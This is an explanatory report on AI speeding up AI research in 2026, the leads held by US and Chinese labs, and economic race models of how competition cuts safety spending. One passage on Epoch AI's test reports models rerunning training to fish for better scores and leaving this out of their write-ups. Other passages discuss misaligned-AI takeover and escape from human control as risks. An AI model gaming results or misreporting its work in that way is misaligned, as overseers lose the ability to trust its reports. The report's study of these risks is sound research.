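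AI may not have caused the sudden drop. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described the model released around the start of the drop in similar terms. This explanation fits the timing well, and the published losses cannot rule it out.

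The broader capability indices do not show the same break. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use longer outputs. The sevenfold figure therefore does not mean that AI progress has become seven times faster.

### From short tasks to whole research projects

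Time horizons are also growing faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that they now double about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

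Tasks inside a company are messier than benchmark tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those measured inside Google.

Epoch AI tested whether models could carry out a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a new method for post-training, the training that follows pretraining, with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a method that people had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

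On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. Epoch put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for the slowdown. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left them out. A lab that used such results would need people to check them, which would reduce the time saved.

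Epoch then tried newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published method, but did not match the original. Fable 5.1 started to implement the method but stopped after several bad results. So the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. The test covers only one invention, however, and Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

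Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Similarly, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

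AI does much better when a score shows whether a change has worked. In *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, the Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) describes an experiment by the startup Weco in which one agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code. The rewritten code beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years. This may be why models fail at projects of their own but can speed up a lab considerably when people choose the question, set the test, and leave most of the work in between to the AI.

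### When companies measure themselves

Nearly all of the data on speed-ups comes from AI companies, which have reasons both to overstate and to understate them. A large speed-up impresses investors, but it can also trigger a company's own safety rules. Anthropic's policy, for example, sets a threshold that is met when capabilities progress twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

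Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has already met.

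Outside evaluators depend on the companies too. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The company also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, but readers have to trust its judgement on the redacted material, including its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

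### When full automation might arrive

METR's assessment moved several forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's November update, all the forecasters now predict 2027 for AI that can replace human researchers. Before that, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. OpenAI said in September that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern" on schedule, and it still aims for a full AI researcher by March 2028. Kwa's forecast of 99 percent automation in about 2032 dates from February, before most of these measurements.

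Most of the disagreement is about whether the speed-up will keep growing. Suppose full automation would take five years at the old pace. It would take two and a half years if progress stayed at twice that pace, and 15 months if the speed-up instead doubled every six months, from 2 to 4 to 8 times the old pace.

METR's data cannot settle this, because they give only one average for a whole year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic told METR that they had seen "signs of life" there. The 2027 forecasts can come true only if those signs turn into reliable research within about a year. On the only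 invention Epoch has tested, the best model that had not seen the answer achieved 15 percent of the human gain.

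## What faster research does to a leader's head start

If the 2027 forecasts are right, a head start of a few months will soon give a much larger advantage than it does today. Suppose software efficiency doubles every D months and a rival is L months behind. The leader's software is then 2^(L/D) times as efficient as the rival's. If doubling takes six months, a three-month lead makes the leader's software about 1.4 times as efficient. If doubling takes one month, the same lead makes it 8 times as efficient, so with equal chips the leader can run eight times as many AI researchers.

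Faster research can therefore reduce the number of developers even if no labs merge. Suppose a leader has three rivals that are one, three and six months behind, and a lab loses its customers and investors once its software is less than half as efficient as the leader's. All four labs survive if software efficiency doubles every six months, but only the leader and its closest rival survive if it doubles every month.

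### Three months on an accelerating path

In an illustrative path from Gan's model, the leader takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress accelerates, so the leader is only halfway after about 15 months and covers the second half in about three. The table puts the start of the path at 0 and the end at 100, and includes a rival that follows the same path three months behind.

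| Months since the leader started | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 9 | 18 | 10 |
| 12 | 29 | 18 |
| 15 | 49 | 29 |
| 18 | 100 | 49 |

The rival stays exactly three months behind, but the gap in capability grows from 4 points to 51. Even a rival one month behind would be only three quarters of the way to the finish when the leader got there.

Gan assumes that, with the same compute, AI at the end of the path makes research ten times as fast as AI at the start does. AI at the midpoint makes it about three times as fast, so a leader that has just finished can do research about three times as fast as the rival at 49, rather than twice as fast.

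The table also assumes that the rival gets its chips three months later than the leader. Compute in the model doubles every six months. If the rival starts three months late but has as much compute as the leader on every date, it has more chips at each capability level than the leader had at that level. It then finishes only about 1.1 months after the leader, so its lag in time shrinks by almost two thirds. But the rival is at 71 when the leader reaches 100, so the capability gap still grows from 4 points to 29.

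### The gaps in late 2026

The top American companies are almost level. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Eight days after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, the closest Gemini had been to the frontier since February (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

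Chinese labs are further back. In *America and China*, a Freedom Frequency article, Dan Wang puts them six to nine months behind. Open-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone can download, provide another rough measure because the best of them are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a closed model first matched each one's score. On December 3, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, but the measured lag grows by a day every day between releases.

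The lag also depends on the test. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap in cybersecurity than Raschka did overall. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the cyber gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has stayed about the same since. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the private-test figure may be closer to the truth.

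If progress is accelerating, each month of lag should mean a larger gap in capability. Epoch AI once measured an average open-weight lag of three months, or about 7 points on its index. For the period since January 2026, it gives four months, or 8 points. This works out to about 2.3 points per month of lag in the earlier measurement and 2.0 in the later one, so these averages do not yet show the effect. But the lags are rounded to whole months, and rounding alone could account for the difference.

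The compute gap between the United States and China is much larger than the gap between their models. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of about seven to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that Horinger had as much compute as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the site's power capacity, and chip sales to work out which chips it held. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much compute, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind it until at least 2028.

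China is further behind in producing its own chips than in its stock of chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. If China could no longer get foreign chips, the compute gap would probably widen.

### What widens a lead

A leader can use its best models for its own research before it sells them. Until then, rivals cannot build on the models, copy them, or tell how far behind they are. If a leader keeps each new model private for three months and its rival releases models immediately, a lag of three months measured by release dates would be a true lag of six. Raschka acknowledges that labs may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models.

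A lab that keeps a model secret instead of selling it gives up revenue and user feedback. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies training directly on user feedback as an area where closed labs could pull ahead of open-weight developers. Revenue pays for chips and salaries, and Wang thinks American labs' higher revenue helps them attract many of the world's best AI engineers, including Chinese researchers who come for the pay, compute and colleagues.

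More compute lets a lab run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Parrack argues that this makes a compute advantage matter more as AI improves, because chips increasingly do work that used to need people. How much more it matters depends on how quickly the returns to compute diminish. In Gan's calibration, the pace of research at a given level of capability grows with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling compute only doubles the pace.

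But national totals can mislead, because individual labs do the research and no American lab has all of America's chips. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If four American labs each had a quarter of the American total and one Chinese project had all of China's, the nine-to-one advantage would shrink to 2.25 to one for each lab, and each would do research only 1.5 times as fast as the Chinese project.

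### What narrows a lead

Followers do not have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. A published paper gives them the method, and even a product launch shows them that something is possible. Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that their old lab never published. These job changes narrow the gaps between American labs, although Chinese researchers who move to the United States add to the American lead.

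A lab that waits also needs less compute to copy a model. If software efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, as it has recently by some estimates, copying the model a year later takes only 40 percent of the original training compute.

A follower can also copy the leader's model through distillation, which means sending it a large number of questions and training another model on the answers. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) attributes Chinese labs' closeness to the frontier to distillation, smuggled Nvidia chips and Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside China. In November, the US government and American labs moved to block all three. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months.

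A rough calculation shows why copying may matter. New AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If software efficiency grows just as fast, effective compute grows about sixfold a year, and a country with one ninth of the compute should be about 14 months behind even if it knows the same algorithms. The measured lags are shorter. Copying could explain the difference, but so could American compute being split among several labs, which also use much of it to serve customers.

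Theft of model weights could suddenly erase a lead. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests discounting the American lead for the chance that China steals the weights. If there is a one-in-three chance that theft wipes out a nine-month lead, the expected lead is six months. However, a thief would still need chips to run the model, and the weights do not include the methods for training the next one.

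Open-weight releases give the same head start to everyone with enough chips to run the model. A lab that was a year behind can start from Kimi K3.1 Pro and be about three months behind, at least in the model it can use. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing weights can suit a developer that is short of compute. Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because it didn't have enough chips to meet demand. Once the weights were released, other companies could run the model on their own chips.

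Copying keeps the capability gap small only if it speeds up along with research. If it always takes three months to collect outputs, train a copy and test it, the follower stays three months behind, and the capability gap still grows as the leader's doubling time shrinks. AI could make copying faster too. But if the leader keeps its best models private, followers can distill only older ones and have to rely on theft, leaks or their own research for anything newer.

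A leader is most likely to pull away if the returns to research stay well above 1, it keeps its discoveries secret, and it has more compute than its rivals. Followers catch up if the returns fall below 1 and the leader's progress slows while followers are still making the easier discoveries. They also catch up if the leader nears the limits of software, because it then advances little in the three months a rival might take to reach the same point.

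### Whether a lead could become decisive

A lead is decisive if it lets the leader impose its will on its rivals or stop them from ever catching up. GovAI warns that an intelligence explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones. Suppose the leader makes five years of progress, at today's pace, in six months. A rival three months behind could then be more than two years of progress behind, and further if most of the progress came at the end. While ahead, the leader could find flaws in the rival's computer systems, design weapons, or earn enough to outbid the rival for chips and staff.

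But the leader would have to act before the rival caught up, and much of what makes a country powerful takes longer than three months to build. Better software does not immediately produce factories, missiles or robots. GovAI also notes that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke rivals into an international conflict, which makes a lead less secure than the difference in capability suggests.

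A decisive lead for one American lab over the others looks unlikely at present. Claude Fable 5.2 was the sole leading model for about a week. An intelligence explosion could change this, but only if one lab pulled away before its rivals had automated researchers nearly as good as its own or gained its staff and ideas. A decisive American lead over China is more plausible, because the United States is already several months ahead and has far more compute.

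### Spending a lead on safety

A leader can use its head start to make its models safer by pausing, or by moving compute from capability research to safety, until its rival catches up. If it leads by three months, a complete pause gives it three months for this work.

A leading lab can do more safety research before its rival catches up by slowing down than by pausing completely. Suppose the two labs have equal compute and the rival advances at a steady pace. Under Gan's rule that quadrupling compute doubles the pace, halving a lab's research compute slows it by only about 29 percent. If the leader moves half of its research compute to safety, the rival needs about ten months to close a three-month gap. In that time, safety research gets as much compute as the leader's whole research programme would use in five months. In a complete pause, it would get three months' worth.

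A leader also has to decide when to slow down. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises research notes on what a company should do in "Plan C", a scenario in which a responsible developer leads by one to twelve months and is willing to slow down for several of them. The notes recommend pausing by default once AI can take over both AI research and safety research, provided the AI can be made trustworthy. By then AI can do much more of the safety work, and researchers can study the kind of system they are worried about. The company should use most of its lead then but keep some, because the AI systems that take over will also need time to make their successors safe.

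Waiting is risky if the lead is shrinking. In the example where both labs always have the same compute, a leader that pauses in month 3 has about 2.6 months before its rival catches up, but only 1.1 months if it waits until it has finished. A leader that waits may also lose control of its models before the planned stopping point. The strategy in the notes involves taking that risk in exchange for more time later.

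Even the people recommending this plan say that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably its most likely outcome, because a few months may not be enough time for safety work. In the worse "Plan D", the leading company keeps training more capable models and its safety team cannot stop it, so the company may never use its lead for safety work.

A leader has several reasons to refuse to slow down. It may not know how large its lead is, since rivals can hide their best models. Its chief executive will probably want to stay ahead, and can argue that a less careful rival would otherwise take over, though the notes warn that this argument may be self-serving. A company could instead stop completely, let itself be overtaken and give its safety research to the new leader, but according to the notes this is unlikely to be politically feasible within companies. Governments face a similar temptation to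 stay ahead. Forethought points out that a larger American lead would leave more time to pause, but that stopping might be politically harder for a country that built its lead to beat China.

The leader loses very little by slowing down if its rival relies mostly on what leaks from the leader. When the leader slows, there is less to steal, so the rival slows too. The notes suggest that American companies in this position could match the pace China would set by itself. Parrack also thinks the United States has room to slow down, because its main advantage over China is compute rather than a few months of research. A country that can do research three times as fast could rebuild a lead it had given up, as long as export controls kept working and it noticed in time that it was falling behind.

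A single company cannot use the national lead to slow down on its own. If Anthropic had paused when it released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI would have caught up in about a week, even though the best Chinese models were months behind. The United States can use those months only if all of its leading labs slow down together.

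## Why competing developers spend less on safety

A lab that pauses to make its models safer gives up part of its lead, and smaller precautions also take chips and time it could use to get ahead. Two economic models, from 2013 and 2026, predict how much competing developers will cut their precautions and how this depends on the number of competitors.

Racing can also make safety work less useful. Much of this work is risk evaluation, such as forecasting when models will become too dangerous for the available safeguards. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that such a warning loses much of its value if the developer can't afford to stop. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people.)

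### Winning by taking fewer precautions

In a 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's level of safety. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

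A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the same between all teams, and each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. Each team chooses its safety level once to maximize its average payoff, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

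Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win by choosing slightly less than s − d. Its payoff is then about s − d, the chance that its own AI works. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile if

s − d > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader therefore stays ahead only if its safety is d/e or less. It has no reason to want less than d/e, because its own payoff is s. If d/e is above 1, it can be completely safe.

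With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4. To win, the rival would have to lower its safety to 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2, the same as it gets by losing (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader chose 0.6, the rival could win with 0.4 and get a payoff of 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it gets by losing. The leader would then cut its own safety to regain the lead, and the two would keep lowering their safety in turn until the leader reached 0.4.

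The chance of disaster is then 60 percent, even though the more capable team wins, as it would have if neither team had cut safety. Both teams would be better off if the leader won with complete safety. The leader's payoff would be 1 instead of 0.4, and the rival's would be 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the leader can't choose complete safety unless the rival promises not to take advantage of it, and the model includes no way to enforce such a promise.

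A smaller gap means less safety. At the same enmity, a gap of 0.02 leaves the leader with a safety level of only 0.04.

Adding teams shrinks the average gap between the top two. If n teams have random capabilities between 0 and µ, they divide that range into n + 1 stretches with the same average length. The gap between the top two is one of these stretches, so it averages µ/(n + 1), which is one third of the range with two teams and one sixth with five. With µ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, the paper's formula gives a 42 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 67 percent with five.

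### What the teams know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams with less information: either each team knows only its own capability (private information), or it doesn't know even that (no information). The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give at enmity 0.5. The largest possible difference in capability matters as much as dropping all precautions at µ = 1, and five times as much at µ = 5.

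| | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 5 | 5 teams, µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Private information | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Public information | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

The case with no information shows most simply why extra teams make each team less careful. At µ = 1, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point, however many rivals it has. But the cut does harm only if the team wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five. Adding teams therefore reduces the expected harm from a cut without reducing the gain, so two teams choose complete safety, while five choose a safety level of only 0.4.

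Extra teams don't always raise the risk of disaster. With no information, the risk stays at zero as long as the number of teams is no more than µ/e, which means up to ten teams when µ = 5 and enmity (e) is 0.5. With private information and a large µ, extra teams can make the race safer. A team that knows it is weak takes risks because it has little chance of winning otherwise, while a strong team can be careful and still have a good chance. The strongest team always wins, so a disaster is likely only if all the teams are weak, which is less likely with more teams. At µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

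"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) concludes that the race is always safest when developers know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Whether it is more dangerous for them to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the enmity between them and on how much capability matters to winning. The paper described AI developers as close to having no such information, because they knew their own resources but not how hard it would be to build powerful AI. Labs know more now because they can test one another's public models within days of release, although they can't see what their rivals are keeping private.

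The leading American labs were almost level in late 2026, so the formula d/e predicts that the winner would take hardly any safety precautions unless there was almost no enmity between them. This prediction assumes that even the smallest advantage is certain to win the race.

### When luck also decides the winner

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) calls it extreme to assume that the best performer always wins. In its model, better performance raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it, and the more it raises that chance, the more decisive the race. The paper finds that, under most conditions, more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones. The published version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), reports the same result.

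Teams can choose more safety when luck plays a larger part in who wins. In a simplified example, two equally capable teams have enmity of 0.5, and a team's chance of winning rises steadily as it cuts its safety below its rival's. If a cut of 0.1 raises that chance from 50 to 60 percent, both teams choose complete safety. If the same cut raises it to 70 percent, they choose a safety level of 0.5, and if it makes winning certain, they choose 0.2. In the 2013 model, where any cut is enough to win, two equally capable teams choose no safety.

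AI research involves a lot of luck, so a lab that skips a month of testing may gain nothing from it. But if AI takes over research and a month's lead becomes much more valuable, skipping that testing could have more effect on who wins the race.

Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a lab in third place can also lose control of its models. The race becomes more dangerous the more the total risk depends on the losers' precautions, because losers tend to be the less capable developers, which take fewer precautions. And if everyone's precautions count, each developer can save money by relying on the others to be careful.

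### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on safety lowers the chance of "doom", an existential catastrophe, but it delays AGI and makes the firm less likely to reach it first. In the model, being first is extremely valuable, and a catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

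One paper finds that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, they spend less of it on safety and more on speed. As a result, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

A much simpler race, with invented rules, shows how this can happen. Several firms split a total budget of 100 units equally. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the firms' total spending on speed. If it wins, its chance of causing a catastrophe is the fraction of its own budget that it spent on speed. A firm gets nothing if it loses or if there is a catastrophe.

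When two firms split 100 units equally, each spends a third of its share on speed, so the chance of catastrophe is 33 percent. When five firms split the same 100 units equally, each spends 44 percent of its share on speed, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 44 percent.

Extra speed raises a small firm's chance of winning proportionally more than a large firm's. When one of two equal firms spends 1 percent more on speed, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5 percent, because its spending is half of the total. For one of five equal firms, the chance rises by about 0.8 percent. The firms would all do better if they all spent less on speed. If two firms each spent only 10 percent of their budgets on speed, each would have a 45 percent chance of winning without a catastrophe, compared with 33 percent when they race.

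Merging the competing developers into one firm that keeps all their chips and staff reverses the drop in safety spending. A single firm has no rivals to beat, so its only reason to hurry is to get the benefits of AGI sooner. Adding a firm may have a different effect if it brings its own chips and staff instead of taking a share of the existing ones.

In an earlier model by one of the three authors (Polborn, 2025), by contrast, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. All the competitors choose the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless one determines which levels can be an equilibrium. So whether each extra competitor makes a race more dangerous depends on the details of the race as well as on the shared danger.

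### Why firms race when they expect to lose by it

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from AGI only below a critical market size. Above that size, competition makes AGI so dangerous that its expected value to the firms is negative, but they still race.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that being first is worth 100 to a firm and a catastrophe is worth −200 to every firm. With two firms in the race, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, so winning is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200, or 70 on average. With six firms, the chance is 40 percent, and winning is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20. A firm with no rivals would refuse to build AGI on those terms. But if a rival builds it first, the firm gets none of the benefit and still faces the same chance of catastrophe, for an average of −80, so it would rather win.

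Dziuda gave the same reason in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. A firm that stays out of the race still suffers if the race ends in catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Her co-author Bueno de Mesquita thinks this could explain why some AI companies ask for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that slows everyone down would relieve the pressure on them to sacrifice safety, so they could support it out of self-interest.

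*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different kind of model and calls these conditions the "suicide region". A firm that expects the same catastrophe whether or not it races has no reason to factor the catastrophe into its decision. This contradicts the logic of nuclear deterrence, in which the threat of a big enough shared disaster makes everyone hold back. The argument is weaker for a firm whose own speed adds a lot to the danger, since that firm can reduce the risk by slowing down.

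In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. If the number of firms is below the critical size, the extra resources can also lower the chance of catastrophe, because firms can spend more on both safety and speed, but above that size they raise it.

Timing may explain the change. A firm that expects to gain from AGI wants it soon, so it has a reason to spend on speed even if it ignores its rivals. If all the firms become richer, AGI will arrive soon anyway, so the firm can spend a larger share of its budget on safety. A firm that expects to lose from AGI would like to delay it. The richer its rivals are, the less it can delay AGI by slowing its own work, so it has less reason to slow down.

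Limiting access to chips could delay AGI, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms are racing. A limit could make AGI safer in a crowded race, but it could leave two or three firms that still expect to gain with less to spend on safety. The number of firms at which the effect reverses depends on how much they value the prize and how much they fear a catastrophe. No one has reliably measured either, so the race between the six leading American and Chinese labs could be above or below that number.

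In the model, one firm could also make the race safer by convincingly committing to move slowly and spend more on safety, because its rivals respond by slowing down too. A cautious government project could have a similar effect. A firm that only announces good intentions could still speed up in secret, so its rivals would have less reason to slow down.

### Races between states

States may be able to delay deploying a technology until they understand it better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. At level 3, the technology is safe and always works. Below level 3, a state can wait, or it can deploy the most powerful version it can build and risk a disaster. At level 2, it can also deploy a weaker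 version that it understands better. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing lowers a state's payoff by e, which represents the enmity between the two states and is less than 1.

Safer technology can make this race more dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, the weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states can serve their own interests by agreeing to wait. They then deploy only the weaker version, and only if the state that is behind catches up before either reaches level 3. If the chance is below about 17 percent, both deploy their most powerful versions immediately.

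Suppose researchers cut the risk of the most powerful version from 25 to 15 percent. With the example's other numbers, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 percent to about 16 percent, because the states now use a version they had been too afraid to deploy. This is risk compensation, like driving faster after putting on a seat belt. When enmity is high, states are more likely to be using their most powerful versions already, in which case making those versions safer reduces the total risk.

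Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes withhold a partial safety improvement until it is large enough to outweigh the extra risks that states will take in response. Researchers could also try to make a less powerful version of the technology safer, so that states have a reason to choose it. This advice is hard to follow in AI, because researchers rarely know how much a new method will reduce the risk or what their government will do with it.

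The paper also disagrees with the 2013 model about close races. A tie is safer than a gap when the laggard badly wants to win and has a decent chance with the technology it already has. Such a laggard may deploy something it barely understands. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better. The leader may also deploy early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

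A laggard that has little chance of winning, or that could tolerate losing, prefers to wait, and the race then becomes more dangerous as the laggard catches up. With three states, the safest arrangement can be a three-way tie, one leader with two laggards, or two leaders with one laggard. Which one is safest depends on the level of enmity and on how well the laggards' technology works, but more enmity never makes the race safer.

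In the 2013 model, a smaller lead always means less safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states can gain both power and safety by waiting, so a lagging state has less reason to take risks as it catches up. Which description fits the United States and China depends partly on what Chinese leaders believe. They are more likely to take risks if they think both that an American victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster and that they could still win with AI models several months behind the American ones.

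### Changing speed during the race

As Fudenberg and Koh point out, the 2013 and 2026 models are static, meaning that developers make one decision and can't change it. Real labs can speed up when a rival releases a better model, or slow down when a test goes badly. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, firms can watch their rivals and stop if those rivals stop.

Restraint can be easier when labs can repeatedly adjust their pace. A lab that slows down this month can speed up again next month if its rival doesn't follow, so it risks losing a month's progress rather than the whole race. The threat to speed up also gives the rival a reason to slow down. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) criticises static models because they can't show whether such a threat would sustain an agreement.

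In one model, a leader can share some of its discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The laggard can still start racing again, so the leader has to keep its side of the deal. When the rewards for winning are high, such a deal can require that the gap between the two be neither too large nor too small. So the safety of a close race can also depend on whether the competitors have time to make and enforce a deal.

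### Safety that pays for itself

Much safety work also makes a product better, although both static models assume that safety slows a developer down. Customers want an AI agent that doesn't delete their files or invent legal cases, so a lab that prevents these accidents can sell more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that such work is hard to separate from improving the product, and that fierce competition should lead firms to invest heavily in preventing many kinds of accident.

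To see how much this could matter, suppose we change the 2013 model so that a team recovers half the performance it gives up for safety, making its score c − s/2. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4. The rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.4 to win, and it would again gain nothing by doing so.

But customers don't pay for every kind of safety. A company that buys a coding assistant will notice broken code, but it can't easily tell whether the model would try to escape human control in a situation that has never come up. The insurance paper argues that short-term pressures in the race for market dominance lead labs to neglect research on rare, catastrophic risks. Market pressure could therefore make AI products more reliable while doing little to prevent the disasters in these race models.

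Safety work can also speed up capability research. If a new training method makes AI agents follow instructions more reliably, a lab can trust them with longer research tasks and may build its next model sooner. The lab therefore has a commercial reason to do this work, but faster progress leaves less time to prepare for more dangerous models. Gan notes that stronger models can also change how productive safety research is. A lab that expects better AI to do safety work more cheaply has a reason to put some of that work off.

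## How adding developers changes the risk in a worked model

Gan estimates how much each extra lab adds to the risk of catastrophe. The model follows labs that start at the same point, from automated machine learning engineering to AI that is better than human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get there in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. If a common rule held all three to the pace that is best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to 6 percent.

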